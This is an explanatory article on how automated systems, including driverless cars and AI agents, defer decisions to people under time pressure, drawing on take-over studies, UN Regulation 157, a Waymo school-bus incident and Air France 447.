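# When deferring to human oversight is costly or dangerous under time pressure

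## How asking a person works as a safeguard, and what time pressure changes

Many automated systems are designed to stop and ask a person when they are unsure. This rule is harder to follow when time is short, as in the following example with invented numbers. A driverless taxi is driving down a city street at 50 km/h with a van close behind it. Its sensors detect a dark shape on the road 60 metres ahead, which could be an empty bag or a lump of concrete. The taxi can send the picture to a person in a control room, but it will reach the shape in a little over four seconds, and after two seconds it will be too close to stop gently.

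*Deferral* means passing a decision to a person instead of making it automatically. Designers have good reasons to favor it: automated systems tend to do worst on unusual cases, which people often handle fairly well, and a system that asks only about those cases lets one person oversee many machines. The evidence on how well this works comes mainly from driving, medicine and software agents, where the time available to respond varies enormously. A driver may have seconds, a doctor reading a scan perhaps hours, and a manager whose agent is comparing suppliers until the end of the week.

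The *time budget* of a question is the time from when a system could ask it to when a decision stops being useful. It depends on which action the decision is meant to allow. The taxi has two seconds if the aim is a gentle stop (braking at 3 m/s²) and about 3.3 seconds if a hard stop will do (7 m/s²). An answer that arrives between those two times can still keep the taxi from hitting the concrete, but only if the taxi brakes hard in front of the van. *Response latency* is the time from sending the question to receiving a usable answer, including the time the person takes to notice the question, understand it and decide. An answer can help only if the latency is within the time budget.

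Published figures for "latency" often cover much less than this. *Advice not control*, the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its remote staff, gives a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. With the quicker connection, the signal's round trip would take about 0.3 of the two seconds available to the taxi in the illustration, leaving the person 1.7 seconds to notice the request, look at the picture, decide and press a button.

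### From doubt to answer, step by step

The ask-when-uncertain scheme has five steps. First, the system estimates how uncertain it is, usually as a probability that its next action is right. This estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the actions it rates as 90 per cent likely to be right are right. An overconfident system makes many of its mistakes without asking a person first.

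It then compares the estimate with a threshold. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for messages from AI agents to people, writes the comparison as

P(next action | current state) < ε

where the designer fixes the number ε beforehand, and the agent contacts a person whenever the inequality holds. The protocol has two further triggers that ignore confidence altogether: an action with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or moving money, and an agent that goes round in a loop or runs past its permitted number of reasoning steps. Designers can also replace the fixed threshold with *learning to defer*, which means training a model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human expert's. The attraction is that the model can learn where the expert is weak too, whereas a threshold on the model's own confidence contains nothing about the expert.

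The third step is to send the question. An A2H message carries the reason for the request, the context and the input that the agent needs. The system then waits for an answer and acts on it, which need not mean obeying it. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that it questioned seven US companies in 2026 and heard much the same from all of them, but was not convinced. Federal investigators had found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. One case doesn't show how often such a check fails, but it does show that the check can fail.

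The inequality does not include time, so two cases with the same probability get the same treatment, even if the person has all afternoon for one and two seconds for the other. This is tolerable only while several other conditions hold.

### What the scheme takes for granted

For the scheme to protect anybody, five assumptions have to be true, and time pressure can undo each of them.

- Someone is available. A short time budget may run out while the only person on duty is dealing with something else.
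- That person answers in time. A perfectly competent answer that takes eight seconds is worthless to a taxi that has two.
- The person understands the case. In a hurry, they have to pick it up cold from one picture and a line of text, although the system may have been tracking the scene for minutes.
- The person is more reliable than the system. Haste can drag people's accuracy down, possibly below that of the machine that asked.
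- Waiting does no harm. Traffic keeps moving while the system waits, patients get worse, and offers expire.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) present a mathematical model of several AI agents that share one busy person, and they state which of these assumptions they keep. Answers in the model are always correct, but in each period the person is available only with probability *a* and can answer at most one question. Each period of delay adds a fixed penalty, which suits a case like a delayed purchase. The model has no deadline after which an answer becomes useless.

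When a decision has a deadline, a designer who plans around the average response time can often get the answer too late. Suppose *a* is one quarter, only one question is waiting, and the decision must be made within four periods. The answer comes in the fourth period on average, but the chance that the person looks in during none of the four is (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent.

### Cars with a driver on call, and cars without one

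Automated driving has the most developed vocabulary for these problems. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the familiar levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human drives with help. At levels 3 and 4, the car can do all the driving under limited conditions, such as in a motorway traffic jam or a mapped city centre. These two levels differ in whether a person or the car has to handle the situation when the car cannot continue driving.

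At level 3, the fallback is normally the person in the driver's seat. They need not watch the road, but they must be fit to drive and must react when the car issues a *take-over request*, a signal to resume control from the automated driving system. (SAE International calls this a "request to intervene".) SAE compares them to someone who notices a telephone ringing without having been listening for it. The car keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request.

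The *take-over time* is how long the driver takes to intervene. Researchers measure it from either the take-over request or the critical event to the driver's first real intervention. The two starting points can give quite different figures for the same driver, so anyone comparing take-over times has to check which one was used. If the driver never reacts, the vehicle may have a separate function that brings it to a controlled stop in its own path. This is an example of a *time-out*, where a system stops waiting for a person and does something else.

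A level 4 car has no such driver to fall back on. *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes level 3 as "you must be available to take over upon request" and level 4 as "system drives, you ride." A level 4 car must therefore be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* without help. This is the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue.

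A driverless vehicle may still have somebody to ask. In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere advises the vehicle without steering it, for instance by giving it a new path around unexpected roadworks. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can also drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. SAE International classifies this separately, as remote driving.

In principle, a late answer matters far more at level 3, where safety can depend on the driver's reply, than at level 4, where only the rest of the trip should. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach a remote worker in time.

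Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, doubts that the label settles the matter. Smith considers a car properly level 4 if it reaches a minimal risk condition or keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, but arguably level 3 if it just pauses in a live lane, as no human driver would. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, because even a stop in the car's current path can currently qualify.

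Regulators have not fully closed this gap either. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), one of several proposals for the accompanying guidance, proposes that vehicles leaving their permitted operating conditions aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises another proposal, whose examples of an acceptable end state include the nearest parking spot, the shoulder and a stop in lane. The two are compatible, since a car can aim for a safe place and fail to reach one, but they leave open how often a stop in a live lane is acceptable.

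### Four things an unsure system can do

An unsure system has several choices. It can act now on its best guess, ask and do nothing else until it gets an answer, ask and meanwhile continue with any part of the job the answer will not affect, or try to make the situation safer until it knows more.

Acting now makes most sense when a mistake would do little harm. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that operate computers and robots, points out that a slightly doubtful action may be worth trying if the agent can undo it, but the same doubt may be unacceptable if the action is irreversible. It adds that an agent that asks whenever its confidence dips defeats the purpose of automating the task. Acting alone is also easier to defend under a *standing authorisation*, which is permission given in advance to take a specified action under specified conditions. For example, the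 taxi's operator might have authorised it to steer around any unidentified object if the next lane is clear.

Asking a person and waiting for the answer suits decisions where the situation won't change during the wait, such as a large payment with no due date. This is also the default under the simple rule, and it includes no fallback if the reply is slow.

Often the system can keep working while it waits for an answer. Wang and colleagues describe two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and has asked which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and has asked whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have paused, though probably neither had to, since much of the code for a sales report is the same in any time zone. Working ahead only works if the system can tell which parts of the job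 don't depend on the answer. If it guesses wrong, it has to redo the work.

A *holding action* is anything a system does while it waits, including carrying on with safe work. Slowing down and stopping are stronger holding actions because they change the situation and with it the time budget. If the taxi immediately starts braking at a mild 1.5 m/s², it can wait almost six seconds, instead of two, before it has to commit to a gentle stop, and its brake lights give the van behind an early warning. Holding actions also work well alongside asking a person. In one of SAE International's examples, a level 3 car whose radar has failed issues a take-over request and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds so that the driver can take over in an orderly way.

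### Late answers, harmful pauses and late questions

People who complain that deferral failed for lack of time may be describing any of three situations, each of which needs a different fix.

A person's answer may come too late. Suppose an AI agent finds a cheap fare that an airline will hold until noon, asks the traveller whether to buy it, and gets a yes at one o'clock. The fare is gone, though the agent did no damage by waiting. A quicker reply would have solved the problem, and so would an agreed rule for what the agent does if it has no answer by 11:55.

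In other cases, waiting for the answer causes the harm. For example, a driverless car stops across a junction and asks for help. The answer arrives forty seconds later and is correct and still usable, but the car has blocked an ambulance in the meantime. Faster replies would help, but stopping in a better place would help more, and in some cases the car should not have stopped at all.

Sometimes the real mistake is that the system didn't ask earlier. A *pre-emptive query* is a question that a system asks before a decision is due, because the decision may become urgent. If the taxi's sensors had picked up the shape at 200 metres and the system had asked at once, the time budget for a gentle stop would have been about twelve seconds instead of two. The agent could have seen the airline's noon deadline as soon as it found the fare. Wang and colleagues point out that asking early helps even without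 a deadline, because the agent can do other work while the person answers and so spends less time waiting. They also note that every question takes attention that another agent may need more, and that the agent might have found the answer by itself.

One incident can be all of these at once. Suppose the taxi brakes hard, the van runs into it, and a second later the reply comes back that the object is an empty bag. The answer was late, the stop caused the damage, and a sensor with a longer range would have made the question easy. Hiring faster staff would fix the lateness, but the taxi would still brake just as hard in front of the next van.

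## Measuring how long people need: evidence from drivers taking back control

Researchers have measured response latency most thoroughly in drivers taking back control from an automated car. It is easy to measure there because the request is always the same and a sensor can time the driver's movement in response. The times themselves won't apply to a manager answering an AI agent's message, but much of what slows drivers, such as holding a phone or not expecting the request, has an obvious counterpart in other jobs, as do the mistakes people make when interpreting the figures.

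### A typical experiment

The participant practises for a few minutes in a simulator, which may be a desk with monitors or a full car cabin on a moving platform. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* and found that almost all included a practice drive. The automation then drives while the participant does a side task. Games were the most common, used in 16 of the 36 studies. Some experimenters awarded points, or told participants to exchange as many emails as they could, to keep them from watching the road.

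After a while an obstacle appears, such as two crashed cars blocking the lane, and the car issues a take-over request. The time budget usually runs from the request to the moment the car would hit the obstacle if nobody did anything. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues reviewed 83 articles on take-overs in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (2019). The most common budget was 7 seconds and the average was about 8. A car at 120 km/h travels roughly 230 metres in 7 seconds.

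The simulator logs when the driver's eyes return to the road, hands reach the wheel and feet reach the pedals. Take-over time normally ends when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way down. With these thresholds, merely touching the wheel does not count as an intervention.

Researchers score the quality of the take-over separately, by how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked or swerved, how much the car wandered in its lane and whether it crashed. Studies report these measures much less often than take-over times, so researchers know a good deal more about how soon drivers respond than about what happens afterwards. Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 studies that reported take-over times or measured quality. Only nine reported the time left before a collision, and only eight reported a crash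 rate.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of these experiments, covering 520 average take-over times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The range is wide mostly because the tasks were so different. Participants in one experiment had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds, while those in another had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds.

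To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that everything else stayed the same. The table gives the average differences. An asterisk marks a comparison that is based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Side task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
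| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no side task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 s |
| Visual side task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could see the request coming* | −0.54 s |
| Any take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Using a handheld device delays a driver's takeover by over four times as much as a visual task that leaves the hands free. McDonald and colleagues suggest that this is because drivers have to find somewhere to put the device and set it down before they can take the wheel. The type of alert also matters, because a driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a light on the dashboard.

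People took back control one second faster on their second trial, which was often in the same session as the first. A driver whose car requests a takeover twice a year gets no such practice, so the first trial is the realistic one, and averages that include later trials underestimate how long drivers need. Age had no consistent effect.

A newer meta-regression by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pools 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 driving. According to the summary published by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, take-over requests are associated with 64.7 per cent shorter take-over times, and head-up displays with 14.8 per cent shorter times. Take-over times are 1.8 per cent longer for each extra second of time budget and 14.2 per cent longer for each additional lane.

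Two of its results conflict with the earlier work. Urgent requests were associated with takeover times 36.7 per cent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found averages of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Each step up in traffic volume was associated with times 10.8 per cent shorter, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed people down. Both findings on traffic may be partly right. McDonald and colleagues cite an analysis in which drivers were slowest at around 16 vehicles per kilometre, where it is harder to tell whether there is room to change lanes than on an emptier or fuller road.

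The conflicting findings on urgency are harder to reconcile. A regression across studies compares experiments that differ in many ways, so it can easily attribute the effect of one difference to another. Sekadakis and Yannis also found times 14.3 per cent longer in samples with unequal numbers of men and women, which looks more like a difference between laboratories than a fact about drivers. Comparisons within a single experiment deserve more weight on the direction of an effect, and they support the older finding that people start sooner when they have less time.

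### Why a short deadline produces a fast start

McDonald and colleagues estimate that take-over time rises by about 0.27 seconds for each extra second of time budget, across budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. An earlier analysis that they cite found a rise of 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds. Drivers of ordinary cars show much the same pattern in emergencies, so automation is probably not the cause.

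Part of the explanation is motivation. A driver with thirty seconds to spare has no reason to rush, and can finish a sentence, put the phone down and check the mirrors first. Part of it may be the scene, because an obstacle three seconds away is easier to recognise as a threat than one fifteen seconds away. Drivers under pressure may also skip steps. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations. If that is right, hurried drivers must save time mostly by spending less of it on looking and deciding.

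A measured take-over time therefore depends partly on the deadline set in the experiment. Suppose drivers with a 3-second budget start to act after 2.1 seconds on average. This shows that they can start by then, but it does not show whether they knew what they were doing.

There is a fair amount of evidence that drivers often take back control badly when they have little time. In the studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed, drivers with less time to take over crashed more, braked and swerved harder, and steered less steadily. They also tended to brake where others would have steered around the obstacle. Some may have braked deliberately to gain time to think, which would make the braking itself a holding action. Sekadakis and Yannis likewise found that shorter take-over times were associated with sharper accelerations, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes. The link with crashes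 is only a correlation, and a more severe emergency could easily cause both the quick reaction and the crash.

The gap between taking back control and driving steadily is widest when the car makes no request at all. In a *silent failure*, the automation stops working properly without detecting the fault, so the driver has to spot it. One experiment described by McDonald and colleagues came close to this by switching the automation off once the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to steady the car fully. In another experiment, drivers of a level 2 car got into more situations past the point of no return after a complete failure than drivers who had only adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering.

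McDonald and colleagues found few studies of this kind, so a follow-up project, *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), ran a simulator experiment to help fill the gap. Silent failures matter for any system meant to ask for help when unsure, because an overconfident system fails silently. The 40 seconds is a useful warning, but one experiment is weak support for the exact figure.

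### Why the average is the wrong number to plan with

Response times have a long tail on the slow side, because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found the mean to be about 12 per cent above the median, because a few slow responses pull it up. They also found that the standard deviation rises closely with the mean, with a correlation of 0.82. So when a phone or a weak alert slows drivers down, it also widens the differences between them and delays the slowest drivers most.

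Safety depends on the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their meta-analysis uses mean times, that individual drivers could have taken far longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

An illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose take-over times have a mean *m* of 3 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. The curve for the logarithms has the parameters

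σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = 0.987

and the share of drivers who miss a time budget of *b* seconds is

P(T > b) = 1 − Φ((ln b − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. About 9 per cent of drivers miss a budget of 5 seconds, 2 per cent miss 7 seconds and 0.3 per cent miss 10 seconds. The lognormal shape is an assumption, but a reasonable one. It puts the mean 12 per cent above the median, just as in the real data, and a standard deviation of half the mean is common in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list.

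A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal gives almost the same share of late drivers at 5 seconds. At 10 seconds, it predicts fewer than one late driver in half a million, while the lognormal predicts about one in 370. A designer who has only a mean and a standard deviation, and assumes a bell curve, will badly underestimate how often long delays occur.

If holding a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time and the standard deviation stays at half the mean, the share of drivers who fail to take back control within 7 seconds rises from 2 per cent to about 10 per cent.

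Extending the time budget also helps less than it seems to, because people use some of the extra time. Suppose the 3-second mean came from an experiment with a 5-second budget. At 0.3 seconds for each second added to the budget, the mean with a 10-second budget would be 4.5 seconds, and 2.7 per cent of drivers would be late instead of 0.3 per cent. The true percentage is probably between the two, since drivers who are taking their time can speed up as the deadline approaches, but those who are asleep can't.

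Many of the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis had about 20 participants, too few to reliably include the slowest drivers. If 2 per cent of drivers fail to take back control within 7 seconds, about two in three experiments of that size will include no such driver.

Liang and colleagues suggest that designers predict the take-over time for the particular driver and situation, then add a buffer. They worked backwards from ten studies that recommend a time budget and found an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. This is a helpful rule of thumb, but the recommended budgets range from 7 to 15 seconds, and researchers used different standards to set them, some focusing on crashes and others on comfort or efficiency. None of these figures shows what share of drivers would take over too late. Liang and colleagues also warn against making the budget too long, because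 drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

### Ten seconds and then a stop: UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) regulates these matters for one type of level 3 system, the automated lane keeping system, which keeps a car in its lane on motorways without input from the driver. The original version, which the United Nations says has been in force since January 2021, limited the system to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself when it has to make an emergency stop because no driver has taken over.

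The regulation calls a take-over request a *transition demand*, and its timing depends on the reason for it. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load that has fallen off a lorry, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue one immediately if a failure affects the system's ability to meet the rules.

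The sequence then runs as follows.

1. At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in displays. It keeps driving, and may slow down, but normally may not stop.
2. After 4 seconds at the latest, it must step up the warning and include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.
3. After 10 seconds at the earliest, if the driver has still not taken over, it begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or otherwise in its own lane.

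The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. After it, the system switches itself off and stays off until someone restarts the engine.

At the top speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². For a planned event such as an exit, it therefore has to request a takeover at least 19 seconds and some 520 metres ahead, unless it slows down during the first ten seconds.

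What happens at the end of the wait protects people more than the length of the wait does. In the simulator, a driver who doesn't take over within the time budget hits the obstacle. Under Regulation 157, the car must keep avoiding collisions during the wait, with full emergency braking if necessary, and it stops if the driver hasn't taken over after ten seconds. Stopping is much better than hitting an obstacle, although stopping on a motorway can also be dangerous. The driver isn't guaranteed the full ten seconds, because the car may begin the stopping manoeuvre at once after a severe failure.

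Manufacturers must also make sure the driver can be reached before the car makes any request. The car must ask the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or undo the seat belt. It must also monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and at least two of these must have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns the driver and, after no more than 15 seconds of warning, asks them to take over. These checks screen out some of the drivers who would be slowest to respond, and few other systems that defer to a person include them.

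The rules for handing over control reflect the difference between responding physically and being able to handle the situation. If a driver responds to the request only by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only after confirming that they are attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take control by steering firmly, or by braking firmly with a hand on the wheel.

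Regulation 157 may soon matter less. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from it if they already have approval under the broader rules for automated driving that UN News reported in June 2026. Those rules were still in a waiting period in early December. The UN received the draft from the responsible committee on 28 July and will treat it as adopted unless there are objections within six months of the UN's notice (United Nations, 2026).

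### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators did not give significantly different average times, which offers some reassurance about the less realistic ones. Drivers may still respond differently on a road, because simulators pose no physical danger. Martens and Zhang list participants' knowledge that they are in an experiment among the limits of the work. That knowledge could make them more alert, because they are waiting for something to happen, or more careless, because nothing is at stake.

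The largest set of road data that Liang and colleagues discuss covers 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers in a 2019 study. Average times ranged by manufacturer from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the meta-analysis. Companies that test automated cars usually employ trained people to watch the road and be ready to step in, so the lower average doesn't show that ordinary drivers, who might be watching a film, take over twice as fast on the road.

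Liang and colleagues searched the literature up to 2025, but their comparison between simulator and road still rests on those 2019 figures. They also cite a study that casts doubt on whether 7 seconds, the most common time budget in simulator experiments, would be enough for most drivers in real take-overs. For a designer in 2026, simulator results are good evidence about what makes people slower and roughly by how much, but weak evidence about how many seconds people need, and weaker still about how long the slowest people take. A designer can safely get those last two figures only from the scheme's own users.

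### How to measure latency in your own scheme

The same methods work for any system that asks people questions, whether in a car, a control room or an office. The following procedure uses the strengths of the driving research and tries to avoid its weaknesses.

1. Measure the full response latency, and don't stop the clock early: opening the message is only the equivalent of a hand landing on the wheel. Log the steps in between as well (delivery, first look, first action), because a slow network and a slow decision need different cures.

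2. Test people in the middle of whatever they will really be doing. If they will be on the phone, in a meeting or handling another request, measure them there. The table above suggests that busy hands and a purely visual alert are each worth more than a second even to a driver, and an office worker with notifications turned off could lose an hour.

3. Send the test questions without warning, and analyse each person's first one separately. Later answers show how fast people become with practice, which is only relevant if the scheme will ask them often.

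4. Cover the hours when the system will ask, including nights, lunch breaks and the ends of shifts. The driving evidence on fatigue is inconclusive: in one experiment people reacted more slowly over a 40-minute drive, while several others found no significant change in take-over time. That is a reason to measure it and no reason to leave it out.

5. Keep the questions that nobody answered. Record them as "longer than the cut-off", since throwing them away removes precisely the cases that matter.

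6. Choose the percentile by dividing the number of late answers you can tolerate by the number of questions you expect. A system that asks 2,000 questions a year and can afford 20 late answers needs the 99th percentile, which is 8 seconds in the lognormal illustration. If it can afford only two, it needs the 99.9th, or 11.6 seconds. The 95th percentile, 5.8 seconds, is enough where lateness is merely annoying. Where one late answer could injure someone, no percentile is good enough by itself, and the system needs something safe to do without an answer.

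7. Apply that percentile to the worst regular conditions, and not to all the data together. Suppose answers take 3 seconds on average by day and 6 at night, with a standard deviation of half the mean in both cases, and a tenth of the questions come at night. A budget of 8 seconds then looks tolerable overall, with about 3 per cent of answers late. At night it fails for one question in five.

8. Collect enough trials to support the claim. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of answers arrive in time, you need 59 independent trials without a single late one. For 99 per cent you need 299, and for 99.9 per cent about 3,000. Thirty questions to each of ten people are worth less than 300 questions to 300 people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Few teams can run 3,000 realistic tests before launch, so claims about very rare delays will have to come from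 records of real use.

9. Measure again once the time budget is in place, because people adjust to the time they are given. Save the answers along with the times, so that someone can check later whether the quick ones were also right.

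## Checking whether hurried answers are right

A person can answer with time to spare and still leave things worse than if nobody had answered. For example, a self-driving car that has stopped because its software can't determine what to do will normally stay stopped until it gets a reply, and a wrong reply can set it moving again.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a driverless Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped on an undivided road at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up pupils. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to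 stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, the agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

The car had already correctly stopped. Without a reply, it might well have waited until the bus moved off, briefly delaying the car behind it. The agent therefore had quite a lot of time to answer, and if they hurried, it was probably because of how the job is organised. Waymo told Senator Markey that its agents take requests from a common pool, that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that it measures agents on correctness and handling time. The NTSB has not published how long this agent took or what was on the screen, so haste is only a plausible explanation. The four drivers who had just behaved as if the bus's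 signals were off may also have misled the agent.

The investigation is still open. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reported early in 2026 that a detailed report would take one to two years. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the regulator, NHTSA, began reviewing on 9 November whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the school bus incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The fix was for software that made cars slow or stop for a bus and then drive on, so the agent's mistake probably doesn't explain all the incidents.

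### Why the car accepted the answer

Waymo and other companies assured Markey's office by letter that their vehicles can reject bad advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can do so safely. Waymo sent its letter five weeks after the Austin incident. Markey had asked about any crash or near miss involving remote assistance, and Waymo withheld that information as confidential.

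These promises may all be true and still offer no protection in a case like Austin. The letters give examples of cars checking a path. Motional's car will not proceed if it detects an object in the way, and Waymo's car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question instead of suggesting a path. The lane ahead was clear, and the danger was a child who might step into it a few seconds later. If the car treated "No" as settling whether the signals were on, any later check that relied on that answer would also have passed. The NTSB has not confirmed this explanation, but a system that can refuse an unsafe manoeuvre may still have no protection against false information.

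### Air France 447: a fast take-over that failed

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. As Flight Safety Foundation explains, the flight control system of the Airbus A330 then did what its designers intended. It rejected the speed data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a backup mode, which gives less protection against stalling. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.)

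According to the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, the captain had left the cockpit for a rest about ten minutes earlier. The two co-pilots were expecting turbulence, and both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator that training season. When they took over, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and starting to roll to the right.

| Seconds after autopilot disconnection | What happened |
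|---|---|
| 0 | One pilot says "I have the controls", steers left and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, about 50 knots lower than before |
| 44 | The roll is under control and the nose is lower |
| 46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| about 61 | All three speed displays agree; the pilot keeps the nose up |
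| 97 | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 | The recording ends |

The crew performed excellently if we measure only take-over time. The pilot took the controls almost at once, and his colleague named the fault within 11 seconds.

The crew lacked *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and being able to predict what will happen next. They noticed that the speeds were missing, but did not work out that the aircraft had been flying normally and only the measurement had failed, or that holding the nose up would slow the aircraft. After about a minute the displays were working again, but by then the aircraft was stalling. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the BEA's conclusion that failed attempts to understand the situation and the breakdown of teamwork made each other worse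 until the crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

*Startle* is an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, and it can make people act quickly and forcefully before they understand what is happening. The pilot moved the stick almost from stop to stop and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The BEA's report, as quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, attributes these excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Startle was only part of the problem, since the pilot was still pulling the nose up long after the first shock.

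A much smaller response would probably have been better. The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. If the pilots had gently corrected the roll and otherwise left the nose and engines roughly as they were, they would probably have had a valid speed reading again while still close to their cruising height. The accident shows that a trained person who is present and reacts very quickly can still make a safe situation dangerous, though one accident can't show how often crews react like this.

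### Does time pressure make people accept wrong advice?

When a system asks for help, it often also shows its own best guess or proposed plan. If hurried people tend to agree with what it shows, their answers add little. Researchers have tested this tendency mostly with AI tools that advise a person who makes the final decision.

The most relevant evidence on experts comes from one pathology experiment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported it, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed it further. Twenty-eight participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI model's estimate on the screen. Half of the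 images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model, which was accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest.

Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 percentage points on average without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the model's advice, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so it helped overall, particularly when time was short.

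Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong advice led an expert to abandon a right answer, meaning one on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a type of DNA test. Experts did so in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7 per cent each time. This is only weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on the rate. Even if all the estimates were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to +4 percentage points, so time pressure could have raised the rate from 7 to 11 per cent without the experiment detecting it.

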